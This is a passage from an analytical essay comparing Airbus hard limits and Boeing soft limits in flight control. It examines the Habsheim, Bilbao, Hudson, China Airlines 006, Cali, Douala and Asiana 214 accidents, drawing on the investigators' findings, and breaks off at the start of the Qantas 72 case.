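The commission tested the flight controls even though the pilots never questioned them. It had good reason to, because the A320's computers change the control law for landing, and the aircraft at Habsheim was flying at about the height where this happens. Below 50 feet, the computers begin to hold a pitch attitude instead of a load factor, and from 30 feet they gradually lower the nose, so that the pilot has to pull back as in a conventional landing.

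The BEA concluded that the nose-lowering never began, because the angle of attack first reached 14.5 degrees, where the stall protection takes priority over the landing law. The stick movements support this. Asseline held the stick almost steady, 6 to 7 degrees back, while the nose continued to rise. If the computers had been lowering the nose, he would have had to pull the stick steadily further back to hold the nose in place.

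The commission also reproduced his final pull in a simulator and in another A320 at a safe height. In both the test flight and the accident, the angle of attack rose by about 1 degree in the last two seconds. The comparison is good but not exact, because the recorder stored most of the relevant values only once a second, while a precise reconstruction would have needed about 40 readings a second.

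Without earlier thrust, the aircraft would still have hit the trees if the pilot had pulled earlier or harder, even though it was only about 10 feet below the treetops and the wing could still have gone to an angle of attack of 17.5 degrees. The commission calculated that such a pull would have taken the angle above 15 degrees before impact. It would also have increased drag. The rear fuselage touched the trees first, and raising the nose lowers the tail, which is another reason to doubt that pulling harder would have helped.

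The BEA's conclusion is believable, but its account doesn't say how far short the aircraft would have been, which matters when the gap is so small. There is better evidence for the narrower point that the limit did not block a climb Asseline had long been demanding. He brought the stick fully back only about a second before the aircraft reached the trees.

Pulling the stick fully back could have stalled an aircraft without protection at 30 feet. The BEA did not examine that possibility, so nobody has shown that the protection saved lives by keeping the descent into the forest gradual, though it may have.

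The case for earlier thrust is much stronger. Airbus's training demonstrations started from steady level flight with the engines already producing considerable power, and full thrust then made the aircraft climb at once. If Asseline had flown that way at the planned 100 feet, he would have been about 60 feet above the trees, with engines that could respond quickly.

The commission attributed the accident to a combination of very low height, low and falling speed, idling engines and late thrust. It also thought that the A320's new features may have made Asseline overconfident. Training had impressed on pilots that they could not exceed the aircraft's limits, but had perhaps not stressed enough that it performs badly at those limits. At the minimum speed for level flight, the wing can produce only enough lift to support the aircraft's weight (1 g), so none is left for a pull-up, and drag is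 high. The BEA recommended teaching A320 pilots that performance limits apply to their aircraft as they do to any other. Asseline treated the protection as a safe starting point for a manoeuvre, although Ziegler had designed it for pilots caught in an emergency.

### Iberia 1456 at Bilbao

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 from Barcelona approached Bilbao with 143 people on board. The pilot flying the aircraft was 24 and had 423 hours of experience. He was completing his training on ordinary passenger flights, supervised by the captain, who had more than 10,000 hours.

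Bilbao lies among mountains, and a south-westerly wind can produce violent turbulence there. The crew had met a 55-knot wind at 6,000 feet, but a minute before landing, the control tower reported only 8 knots at the surface. They disconnected the autopilot at 400 feet and flew the rest of the approach by hand.

Below 200 feet, the aircraft flew through an increasing tailwind and then an updraught, and the flying pilot pushed the stick forward. A downdraught then cut the angle of attack by 5 degrees, and he pulled back, as did the captain. Airbus's computers add the two pilots' stick inputs together, so the combined command soon passed 10 degrees. Another updraught then made the angle of attack rise rapidly.

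In CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), Spain's accident investigators explained how this combination triggered the protection even though the wing was nowhere near a stall. The software, a version called L80, did not use only the measured angle of attack. It calculated a predicted angle:

α_predicted = α + f × (rate of change of α)

The factor f was 0 when the combined pull on the stick was less than 5 degrees, 1 when it was more than 10 degrees, and rose linearly in between. If the predicted angle exceeded alpha-prot, the angle at which protection begins, the computers switched to the protection law. Airbus had added the prediction so that the protection would act sooner when a pilot manoeuvred very aggressively.

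With the flaps fully extended, alpha-prot was 12 degrees. Suppose the actual angle was 9 degrees and rising at 4 degrees per second. If the two pilots' stick inputs added up to more than 10 degrees, the predicted angle would be 13 degrees and the protection would engage. If only one pilot pulled back, by 7 degrees, f would be 0.4 and the predicted angle 10.6 degrees, too low to engage the protection. The actual angle at Bilbao never went above 10 degrees. CIAIAC put its average rate of change in the critical second at 3 or 4 degrees per second.

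Once the protection had engaged, the pilots kept pulling back, but the left elevator moved no more than 3 degrees and the aircraft's pitch stayed below 2 degrees. The aircraft did not flare, meaning its nose did not rise just before touchdown, as it normally would to slow the descent. Two automatic warnings of the high sink rate sounded. The captain selected full thrust below 50 feet, but the engines were idling and could not respond in time.

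The aircraft hit the runway at about 1,200 feet per minute. The recorder showed 4.75 g, compared with about 1 g in an ordinary landing. The nose wheel collapsed, and the aircraft slid and rolled for 1,100 metres. It was too badly damaged to be worth repairing. Twenty-five people were hurt, one of them seriously, apparently all during the evacuation.

### Whether the protection pushed the nose down

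CIAIAC established that the protection prevented the aircraft from raising its nose, and suggested that a second part of the law might then have commanded nose-down just as the aircraft hit the runway. A common reading of the accident goes further, holding that the protection actively lowered the nose. RVS's *IB 1456 hard landing, A320, Bilbao airport, Spain, February 2001*, a short synopsis, describes this happening while the crew tried to abandon the landing.

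This second part is a damping term, which counters a slow oscillation called a phugoid. In a phugoid, an aircraft repeatedly descends, gains speed and lift, climbs, slows down and loses lift, while its angle of attack hardly changes. The protection law needs the damping term because it makes the stick command an angle of attack. The term lowers the nose when the aircraft is slowing and raises it when the aircraft is speeding up. At Bilbao, the tailwind was reducing the airspeed, so the damping term may have reacted as if a phugoid had begun.

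Airbus tested the explanation by computer simulation. It calculated the gusts from the differences between a simulated flight and the recorded one, then fed those gusts and the pilots' stick movements back into the simulator and obtained the same behaviour as in the accident. This match is limited evidence, because Airbus had derived the gusts from the recorded behaviour. It is more convincing that Airbus could not reproduce what the aircraft had done when it ran earlier versions of the software, which lacked the prediction.

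CIAIAC concluded that the aircraft had behaved as Airbus designed it to, and that the accident happened because the protection activated in a combination of gusts, windshear and pilot inputs "not considered in the design". No sensor had failed. The crew had followed established procedures, and the wing could safely have provided what they were commanding.

### How Airbus changed the logic

Spanish and French investigators asked for immediate safety measures in March 2001. Later that month, Airbus told crews of aircraft with the L80 software to land with less flap in gusty conditions and to fly at least 10 knots faster than the minimum approach speed. The lower flap setting raised alpha-prot from 12 to 14.5 degrees, which left more margin for gusts. Crews also had to abandon the landing at once if a sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet.

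The permanent fix was a new software version, L81, certified by the middle of the year. Airbus removed the angle of attack's rate of change from the calculation, so a gust could no longer trigger the protection just by raising the angle quickly. It also made the protection easier to cancel near the ground. With L80, the pilot had to push the stick forward, either slightly for more than half a second or sharply for a shorter time. A pilot about to hit a runway is very unlikely to push forward. With L81, below 200 feet, the protection can also disengage with the stick anywhere from neutral to 8 degrees back, if the actual angle of attack is at least 2 degrees below alpha-prot. French regulators required the change by December 2002.

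FlightGlobal reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection law. In September 1999, before the Bilbao accident, an A320 making a turbulent night approach to St John in Canada touched down short and struck construction barriers. CIAIAC counts this as another incorrect activation of the protection that prevented a gentle flare, although the causes the Canadian investigators identified included optical illusions and the crew's late recognition of the danger.

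In the redesign, Airbus corrected the conditions under which the computers enforce the hard limit, giving pilots more freedom near the ground when the wing is well below the protected angle. It did not let them pull beyond alpha-max or give them a button to switch the limit off. The journalist Tim van Beveren, in *Accident of an Iberia Airbus A 320 in Bilbao*, was therefore only partly right to present the redesign as a move to increase pilots' authority over the automation.

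### What would have prevented the hard landing

The simulations provide good evidence that the protection would not have engaged as it did with the earlier software, which had a hard limit but no prediction. It is harder to say how gently the aircraft would have landed, because it was descending on a steeper path than usual in a changing wind, and a poor flare could still have produced a hard landing.

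CIAIAC also considered smaller changes to the circumstances. If only one pilot had pulled back, the computers would probably not have predicted a dangerous angle of attack. They might not have predicted one with less flap, either. If the windshear had struck higher up, alpha floor would probably have applied full thrust. An earlier attempt to abandon the landing could also have worked. These judgements are reasonable, but CIAIAC did not describe a separate simulation for each of them.

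It recommended that Iberia train its crews not to use both sticks at once without pressing the button that gives one pilot sole control. The advice is sensible, but the captain did what most supervising pilots would do when a trainee's landing starts to go wrong.

The Bilbao accident strengthens Boeing's case in one respect. The computers had the correct angle of attack but acted on a bad prediction of the next one, so the protection took effect well before the stall. A soft limit would have let the pilots pull through it. The usual objection is that overriding an angle-of-attack limit risks a stall, but the actual angle was about 5 degrees below alpha-max, so the pilots had room to do so safely.

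Airbus was nevertheless able to remove the fault while keeping the limit hard, which suggests that the problem lay more in this piece of logic than in hard limits in general. But the crew that night had only a few seconds and no practical way of discovering that they needed to stop pulling.

### US Airways 1549 on the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 struck a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. According to NTSB (2010), a summary by the American accident investigation board, all 150 passengers and five crew evacuated the aircraft. Five people had serious injuries.

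Without engine power, Sullenberger could slow the descent before touchdown only by trading airspeed for lift, and he had little airspeed. In the last 150 feet, the aircraft was slow enough to activate the angle-of-attack protection. Below 100 feet, he gradually pulled the stick back to its stop. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the angle of attack rose from about 8 degrees to about 13 during the final descent, and the aircraft touched down at about 125 knots.

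The protection both helped and hindered the captain. In *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the NTSB found that it let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but also, from an Airbus simulation, that the computers had weakened his nose-up commands in the last 50 feet. The angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, and the aircraft could have reached 17.5 at that weight and flap setting. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes the NTSB report at length.

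The simulation showed the aircraft performing as Airbus had designed it. Like the law at Bilbao, the protection law contained a term to damp phugoids, and the changes Airbus made after Bilbao had not removed it. A standard approximation gives the period of a phugoid as

T ≈ √2 × π × V / g

where V is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 125 knots, or about 64 metres per second, T is about 29 seconds. A flare lasts only a few seconds, so the aircraft had no time to go through even a quarter of such an oscillation before it reached the water. A flare also slows the aircraft, which is the condition in which the damping lowers the nose. A feature that makes sense during a long glide at a high angle of attack therefore worked against the pilot at the moment of landing.

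The angle of attack rose by about 5 degrees, so Sullenberger got part of the flare he asked for. The FAA writes that the protection "inhibited the flare", which could be misread to mean that the computers prevented him from flaring at all.

### What a different control law might have done on the Hudson

If Airbus had left out the damping term below 50 feet, full back stick would have produced a higher angle of attack and more lift, and the aircraft would probably have hit the water with a lower rate of descent. Basic aerodynamics and the Airbus simulation both support this. The size of the benefit is less certain, because an increase in the commanded angle takes time to change the aircraft's path, and the extra drag would have slowed the aircraft. A lower rate of descent would have reduced the force of the impact, which damaged the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin. But a higher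 nose would also have brought the tail into the water earlier, so it is unclear how much of that damage Sullenberger could have avoided.

With Boeing's soft limits instead of a hard angle-of-attack limit, Sullenberger would have had to stop short of the stall himself. The union's simulator trials suggest that this is difficult to do precisely even when pilots know what is coming, and he had one attempt, over water and with no engines. Without the Airbus limit, a very accurate pilot might have flared better, but a slightly less accurate one might have stalled just above the river. The stall is the larger danger, so the evidence favours keeping a limit while letting the pilot use more of the angle below it.

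The investigation also found that Airbus's training material did not explain that features of the protection could weaken a pilot's nose-up commands. The board concluded that pilots would understand the protection better if their training covered this, a finding the FAA (2025) reproduces. Such training would not have given Sullenberger the missing 3.5 degrees once he was in the flare, but a pilot who knows about the damping has a reason to keep more speed for the landing if there is enough height.

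## Four Boeing accidents in which nothing overruled the pilots

At Bilbao and on the Hudson, Airbus's limits held back pilots who could safely have used more lift. Boeing avoids that problem by letting pilots pull as hard as they like, and four accidents help show how useful that freedom is. Defenders of pilot authority cite a 747 that survived about 5 g over the Pacific in 1985, and they could also cite a 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The other two accidents count against their view: a 737 that rolled into a dive after leaving Douala, Cameroon, in 2007 and a 777 that landed short at San Francisco in 2013.

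Only the 777 was fly-by-wire. The other three aircraft had conventional controls, which warned the pilots but did not limit them. Their accidents therefore test the general claim that pilots should be free to exceed the limits, but provide less evidence about the soft limits that Boeing later designed for the 777.

### China Airlines 006 over the Pacific

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later, the engine flamed out. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot could not move the rudder. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, and had to turn it further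 as the aircraft slowed. Flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show that the autopilot eventually reached the limit of how far it could turn the wheel.

| Time | Airspeed | Bank | Control wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:13:05 | 243 kt | about 3° left | about 20° left |
| 10:14:33 | 225 kt | 23° right | about 22° left |
| 10:14:50 | 221 kt | 64° right | about 20° left; captain disconnects autopilot |

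The autopilot could turn the control wheel no further than 22.9 degrees, a limit it reached at 10:13:43. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. By the time he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft had banked 64 degrees. He never used the rudder, and for several seconds he turned the wheel to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling.

The 747 rolled onto its back, pitched down to nearly 70 degrees and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain and first officer saw their attitude displays spin and thought the displays had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and concluded that both men had become disoriented in cloud. The captain pulled back hard, and the recorder measured 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet. After that the speed fell to between 54 and 110 knots, below the stalling speed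 of about 155. The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco.

Two people were seriously injured. The aircraft had lost large pieces of both sides of the horizontal stabilizer and much of the outer elevators. The landing gear had broken some of the fittings that held it up, and the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, had come off its mounts. The wings had bent permanently upwards by two or three inches at the tips, which was within the manufacturer's tolerance. The damage supports the warning that the Airbus executive gave Rogers about lightly loaded aircraft. The aircraft was light after burning fuel for almost ten hours, so its wings could bear the load even though other parts could not.

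### Whether a 2.5 g limit would have prevented the recovery

Rogers cites this flight as a case in which a crew used or needed more than 2.5 g to recover. They certainly used it. Whether they needed it depends on how much height a gentler pull would have cost, which a simple formula can estimate. If an aircraft in a dive at angle γ pulls out at constant speed V and constant load factor n, it loses a height of

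h = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

If the 747 was diving at 68 degrees with a true airspeed of 450 knots, it would have lost about 2,700 feet in a 4.8 g pull-out and about 6,200 feet in a 2.5 g one. The extra 3,500 feet or so would have mattered little at 30,000 feet.

The recorder lost much of its data during the lower part of the descent, so the angle of the dive before the 5.1 g pull is unknown. If it was just as steep, the hard limit would have added about 3,700 feet to that pull-out and about 7,000 feet to the two combined. The crew levelled off with 9,500 feet still below them. These estimates overstate the extra height the limit would have required, because they treat brief peaks of load as if the aircraft had held them throughout.

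The final recovery did not need a high load factor. The captain regained control at about 180 knots. At 180 knots, a wing that stalls at 155 knots in level flight can produce only about 1.35 g, so a 2.5 g limit could not have restrained him. Until then he had lacked a horizon he trusted. The limit would have reduced the margin, perhaps by a lot, but the record doesn't show that it would have made the recovery impossible.

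### Whether envelope protection would have prevented the upset

John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued that an Airbus would never have been in the dive. Aviation Today reports that, by his account, the four-engine A340's low-speed protection would have disconnected the autopilot's altitude hold as the speed fell, and the aircraft would have descended to keep its speed.

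Lauber's answer deals with the loss of speed, but the 747's autopilot ran out of roll control at roughly 235 knots, about 80 knots above the stalling speed, and low-speed protection might not have acted by then. The Airbus roll law is more relevant because it would have opposed the roll from the start. Once the bank reached 67 degrees, the captain turning the wheel to the right would have had no effect.

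The 747's autopilot could use less than half of the aircraft's roll control. It could turn the wheel by at most about 23 degrees, while the captain later turned it by almost 60. A system that could use all of the roll control, or the rudder, would probably have kept the wings level for much longer. Boeing later gave the 777 an automatic rudder, which removes the cause of this upset by adding automation rather than pilot authority.

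The accident also weakens one of Boeing's arguments for controls that move with the autopilot. The 747's wheel moved well to the left and stayed there for more than a minute while the aircraft began to roll to the right. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, and the NTSB noted that pilots do not normally look at it when they scan the instruments.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. He had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between the engine's first fault and the loss of control. His training manual told him to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot. Crews on two earlier flights had lost power on the same engine and continued without trouble. The flight is good evidence that a Boeing can survive far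 more than its design load, but it faced that load because a crew with full authority lost control of a flyable aircraft.

### American 965 near Cali

Ten years later, the crew of a Boeing 757 had full authority over the aircraft and about 13 seconds to respond to a correct warning. On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali from Miami with 163 people on board. The crew had accepted a change of runway and were trying to sort out their route when the aircraft turned off course towards the mountains. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* lists the logic of the flight management system, the computer that stores and flies the route, among the official contributing causes. When a crew selected a direct course to one point, the system removed the points in between from the display.

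The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes the escape attempt. At 21:41:15, the ground proximity warning system sounded "terrain, terrain". The crew applied full power and raised the nose. When the stick shaker started, they lowered the nose slightly and it stopped. They then raised the nose again and it restarted. The cockpit recording ended at 21:41:28. The aircraft struck trees at about 8,900 feet, near the summit of a mountain called El Deluvio, and came down on the far side. Four passengers survived.

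The crew had extended the speedbrakes for the descent, and they stayed out throughout the climb. Speedbrakes are panels on top of the wings that pilots raise to descend faster. They add drag and reduce lift.

### How close the 757 came to clearing the ridge

*American Airlines Flight 965*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the Colombian investigators estimated the aircraft would have been 150 feet above the point of first impact if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to pull up. It would still have been climbing and might well have cleared the trees at the top of the mountain. The investigators could not be more precise because they could not feed the recorded flight into a 757 simulator.

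Rogers quotes another estimate from the same report, that the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had varied the pitch to stay exactly at the angle where the stick shaker starts. He doesn't say whether this figure also assumes that the speedbrakes were retracted. If it does, precise flying alone could have added roughly another 150 feet.

These gains are large compared with the shortfall. *CABLE vs FBW*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes an article by the American pilots' union that put the impact 100 feet below the ridge line. The article also reported that most airliners in such accidents hit within 200 feet of the top of the terrain.

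Neither estimate depends on exceeding a limit. The 757's crew were free to pull through the stick shaker, but doing so would have brought the wing closer to a stall and lost height. They needed to reach the best angle of attack quickly and hold it, and to remember to retract the speedbrakes. An Airbus does both when the pilot pulls the stick fully back and selects full thrust. The computers hold the angle of attack, and the speedbrakes retract automatically. Although Rogers was arguing for pilot authority, he named Cali as an accident in which fly-by-wire might have made a difference.

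The 777 would have helped less. It shows pilots the angle at which the stick shaker will start, which helps them fly the climb accurately, but its speedbrakes stayed out until the crew retracted them. Rogers's committee asked Boeing to make them retract automatically during an escape maneuver. An Airbus would not have guaranteed survival either, because American airlines were not teaching the full-stick pull in 1995, and a crew who pulled gently would have lost some of the aircraft's advantage.

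### The union's terrain escapes in numbers

Rogers ran flight tests in the A330-200 and 777-300 to measure how much a quick pull helps in an escape. He flew both aircraft with colleagues from the union's technical committee, three of them in the 777 and two in the A330. Each escape began at a safe height in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, with the aircraft either ready to land or with wheels and flaps up. The pilots pulled up once at roughly the standard 3 or 4 degrees per second and once much faster, which in the A330 meant full back stick.

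| Aircraft | Speed | Rate of pitch | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, ready to land | 145 kt | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 75–82 ft | 7.8 s |
| A330, ready to land | 145 kt | 6.0°/s (full stick) | 1.44 g | 35–52 ft | 5.3 s |
| A330, flaps up | 250 kt | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps up | 250 kt | 5.5°/s (full stick) | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
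| 777, ready to land | 150 kt | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, ready to land | 150 kt | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
| 777, flaps up | 300 kt | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps up | 300 kt | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

Two rows show a range because Rogers gives different figures in his text and in his table of results.

The height gained afterwards is more striking than the height lost. With flaps up, when the gently flown A330 had just climbed back to its starting height, the one flown with full stick was 172 feet above it. In the 777, the faster pull gained 140 feet. Both gains are more than the 100 feet by which the 757 reportedly fell short at Cali, although a different aircraft at another weight and height would not gain exactly the same amount.

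So a quick pull helps in either design, but it is easier to fly in the Airbus. In the 777, the pilots had trouble stopping at exactly 17.5 degrees nose up and often overshot by 2 or 3 degrees. On one run they pulled to 30 degrees and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet, slowed to 105 knots and stopped climbing even at full thrust. The pilots also found the standard pitch rate of 3 degrees per second impractical, because no instrument shows the rate and pilots underestimate it at high speed. After the tests, United Airlines changed the escape procedure for its Airbuses.

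The comparison has several weaknesses. Rogers published one run for each combination, and with flaps up the 777 flew 50 knots faster than the A330. None of the pilots was qualified on either type, but everyone who flew the A330 was qualified on the similar A320, which may have improved the Airbus results. The pilots also knew the manoeuvre was coming. A crew surprised at night would probably take longer to react, though surprise also makes a simple procedure more valuable.

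No run exceeded 2.25 g, so the A330's load limit never came into play. Rogers's finding that soft limits gave no distinct advantage therefore applies to escapes like these, but it doesn't settle whether a pilot in a fast dive should be able to pull 3 or 4 g.

### Bending the aircraft or hitting the ground

Rogers based that part of his case on upsets, including a simulated one in a Boeing 727. The pilot pulled between 3.5 and 4 g, lost over 5,000 feet and levelled off less than 5,000 feet above the ground. A 2.5 g limit would have reduced the risk of structural damage, but the aircraft would have lost much more height and might have hit the ground. Rogers thought a pilot facing that choice should be allowed to risk the structure.

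He can claim some benefit for escapes from terrain too, if the aircraft is fast enough. An aircraft flying level at a true airspeed of 350 knots takes about 3.7 seconds to turn its path upwards by 17.5 degrees at 2.5 g, and about 2.2 seconds at 3.5 g. By the time the 2.5 g turn is complete, an aircraft that pulled 3.5 g would be about 130 feet higher, which could decide whether it clears a ridge.

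But this calculation assumes that each aircraft reaches its load factor instantly, and Airbus has a strong reply to that assumption. Lauber pointed out that few airline pilots experience close to 2.5 g in training. A pilot afraid of breaking the aircraft is unlikely to pull 3.5 g at once. Even the union's test pilots, who knew that the 777 would let them go further, reached only 2.25 g in their quickest pull with flaps up. An Airbus pilot doesn't need to judge the load and can pull fully back as soon as the warning sounds. Hesitating for the first second or two can lose more height than pulling beyond Airbus's 2.5 g limit would save.

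Rogers's proposed button would in principle offer both. One version would let the pilot raise the limit to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with a second. Lauber replied that an extra half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". That is a fair objection to a button that removes every protection, but Airbus could raise the load limit and keep the limit on angle of attack. Lauber also objected that pilots would need training in when to press the button and that there were no data on which to base it, which is harder to answer.

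For an ordinary terrain warning, the evidence favours Airbus's approach. In a fast, steep dive near the ground, Rogers has the better argument, because a pilot can use more than 2.5 g, although the China Airlines crew's first difficulty was working out the aircraft's orientation.

### Kenya Airways 507 after take-off from Douala

The crew of Kenya Airways Flight 507 also became disoriented in the dark, but at a very low altitude. Their Boeing 737-800 left Douala for Nairobi just after midnight on 5 May 2007, with thunderstorms in the area. All 114 people on board died.

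After lift-off the aircraft tended to bank right, which the captain at first corrected. FlightGlobal reports that 42 seconds into the flight he called "OK, command", the words for switching on the autopilot. The autopilot did not engage, and neither pilot noticed. The investigators never established why the aircraft was rolling right. According to *B738, vicinity Douala Cameroon, 2007*, a summary of the investigation, they also could not determine whether the pilots knew that the autopilot was off.

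For nearly a minute, nobody was flying the aircraft. It rolled slowly enough for the pilots to miss, and there was no visible horizon. In *The Toxic Captain*, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, says the captain was confused when he tried to recover and that his inputs made the bank much worse. An earlier account by the foundation says his erratic inputs began when an automatic warning of excessive bank sounded. The aircraft entered a spiral dive, in which a steep bank and a falling nose reinforce each other.

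Better warnings alone might not have saved the flight. The bank warning worked, but the captain still had to figure out which way to turn. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that he received misleading instructions on how to stabilise the aircraft. Cameroon's inquiry blamed spatial disorientation after a long, slow roll during which nobody scanned the instruments, together with poor crew coordination. *Beyond Redemption* (Lacagnina, 2010) reports that the captain had 8,682 flying hours and that instructors had noted "recurring shortcomings" in his training since 1997. Kenya Airways had reservations about the inquiry's report and questioned how far human error was to blame.

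### What a hard bank limit would have changed

An Airbus in normal law would probably have stopped this sequence before reaching its bank limit. Its roll law works whether or not the autopilot is on, so a slow, unnoticed roll should not develop. If a steep bank had developed, the aircraft would have started to roll back when the captain let go.

If the captain had pushed the stick the wrong way and held it there, the limit would have stopped the roll at 67 degrees. Everyone might still have died, because at 67 degrees and 1 g only about 39% of the lift holds the aircraft up. It sinks fast, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height to lose. Releasing the stick would have started the recovery, but the limit would not have prompted the captain to release it.

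Soft limits like the 777's might also have helped. The 737-800 had no motor to turn the wheel back against the pilot, as the 777 does. That force both warns the pilot and shows which way to turn, and this captain had no such cue. It might have been enough for a pilot who was inattentive but not yet confused. A disoriented pilot can overpower it, convinced that the system is wrong, as the China Airlines crew thought their displays were.

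These are inferences from how the control laws work, but the mechanisms are simple. This is the clearest of the four cases for a hard limit, because the captain was making large inputs in the wrong direction and being able to bank past 67 degrees could not have helped him.

### Asiana 214 at San Francisco

By contrast, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had clear weather and one of Boeing's most advanced aircraft. On 6 July 2013, their 777-200ER hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco with 307 people on board. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

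The aircraft was well above the normal descent path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have set. AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade press account, explains that the crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

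The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the NTSB, in this mode that switched the autothrottle to "hold", in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. He then pushed the nose down. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the autothrottle's change, according to the board's finding, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. They believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at the selected speed.

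As the aircraft descended to the correct path and then below it, the pilot raised the nose to make the descent shallower, and the speed fell. The crew were below 100 feet when they tried to abandon the landing. By then the aircraft "did not have the performance capability" to climb away, according to the NTSB, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

### Why the autothrottle did not wake up

The 777's autothrottle wake-up function is meant for this danger, but it acts only when the autothrottle is inactive. At San Francisco, the autothrottle was still engaged but in hold, a mode in which it does not move the thrust levers and the wake-up function does not work.

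The hold mode has a reasonable purpose, which is to let a pilot set the thrust by hand without a motor moving the levers away from that setting. This is consistent with Boeing's philosophy that the pilot should be able to override the automation. But the pilot didn't know he had taken over the thrust, so he waited for the autothrottle to adjust it.

A small slip in procedure also mattered. On a visual approach, Asiana's crews were supposed to turn off both flight directors at the same moment and then turn one back on. AIN reports that having both off together would have reset the autothrottle and let it control speed again. This was a poor safeguard because it depended on the order in which two people pressed switches that seem unrelated to thrust.

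### What the 777's soft limits did

The 777's main defence against low speed is a force on the control column that grows as the aircraft slows. *Operational Factors*, a slide presentation for the NTSB's meeting on the accident, records that the pilot flying did not trim below 170 knots, so he must have felt the force increase long before the aircraft neared the stall.

The control column resisted the pilot's pull, as Boeing intended, but he kept pulling without recognising what the resistance meant. Pilots pull on the column for many reasons during an approach, so a growing force is easy to mistake for ordinary flying. The NTSB staff noted that he was experienced but lacked critical flying skills, and that Asiana encouraged maximum use of automation, with the autopilot usually on until 1,000 feet. A warning that pilots must feel through the controls is least effective for those who seldom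 fly by hand. The stick shaker, which is unmistakable, activated only about four seconds before impact.

A hard limit on angle of attack would not have done much better by itself. As at Habsheim, the aircraft was low and slow with its engines near idle, and it needed thrust more than stall protection. Airbus's alpha floor might have supplied that thrust, but only if it had triggered early enough for the engines to accelerate. It would have given this crew a better chance, though how much better is uncertain.

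### What the NTSB concluded about the 777 and its crew

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew. According to the board's finding, reposted on airliners.gr, the probable cause included the crew's mismanaged descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. Among the contributing factors, the board listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. This made pilots more likely to be wrong about which mode the system was in.

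Asiana wanted the board to go further. GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a report by the Boston broadcaster, says the airline argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain the proper speed even after a pilot had put it into hold. This would have protected the crew from their mistake, but the autothrottle could then also advance levers that a pilot had deliberately moved to idle. Boeing already accepts that in the wake-up function, so its philosophy is no reason to refuse the same protection in hold when the speed is dangerously low.

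Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said that "even in highly automated aircraft, the human must be the boss", according to World Airline News. He also said that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. The second remark explains the accident better, because the pilot at San Francisco had complete control of the thrust for the last part of the approach. He could have added power at any moment, but he did not know that it would not be added automatically.

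## When the computers act on false data: Qantas 72 and later Airbus cases

The case for a hard limit on angle of attack depends on the computers having the correct angle. At Bilbao they had the correct angle but made a faulty prediction from it. On two other flights, an A330 in 2008 and an A321 in 2014, the measured angle was wrong, and the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not about to happen, while the pilots pulled back on their sidesticks. In October 2025 an A320 also pitched down without a command from its crew, and Airbus recalled thousands of aircraft, though that fault seems to have been in a flight control computer rather than in a protection.

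### Qantas 72 off Western Australia

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. Three identical air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack vane, supplied its flight control computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigators, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, at 12:40:26 local time.

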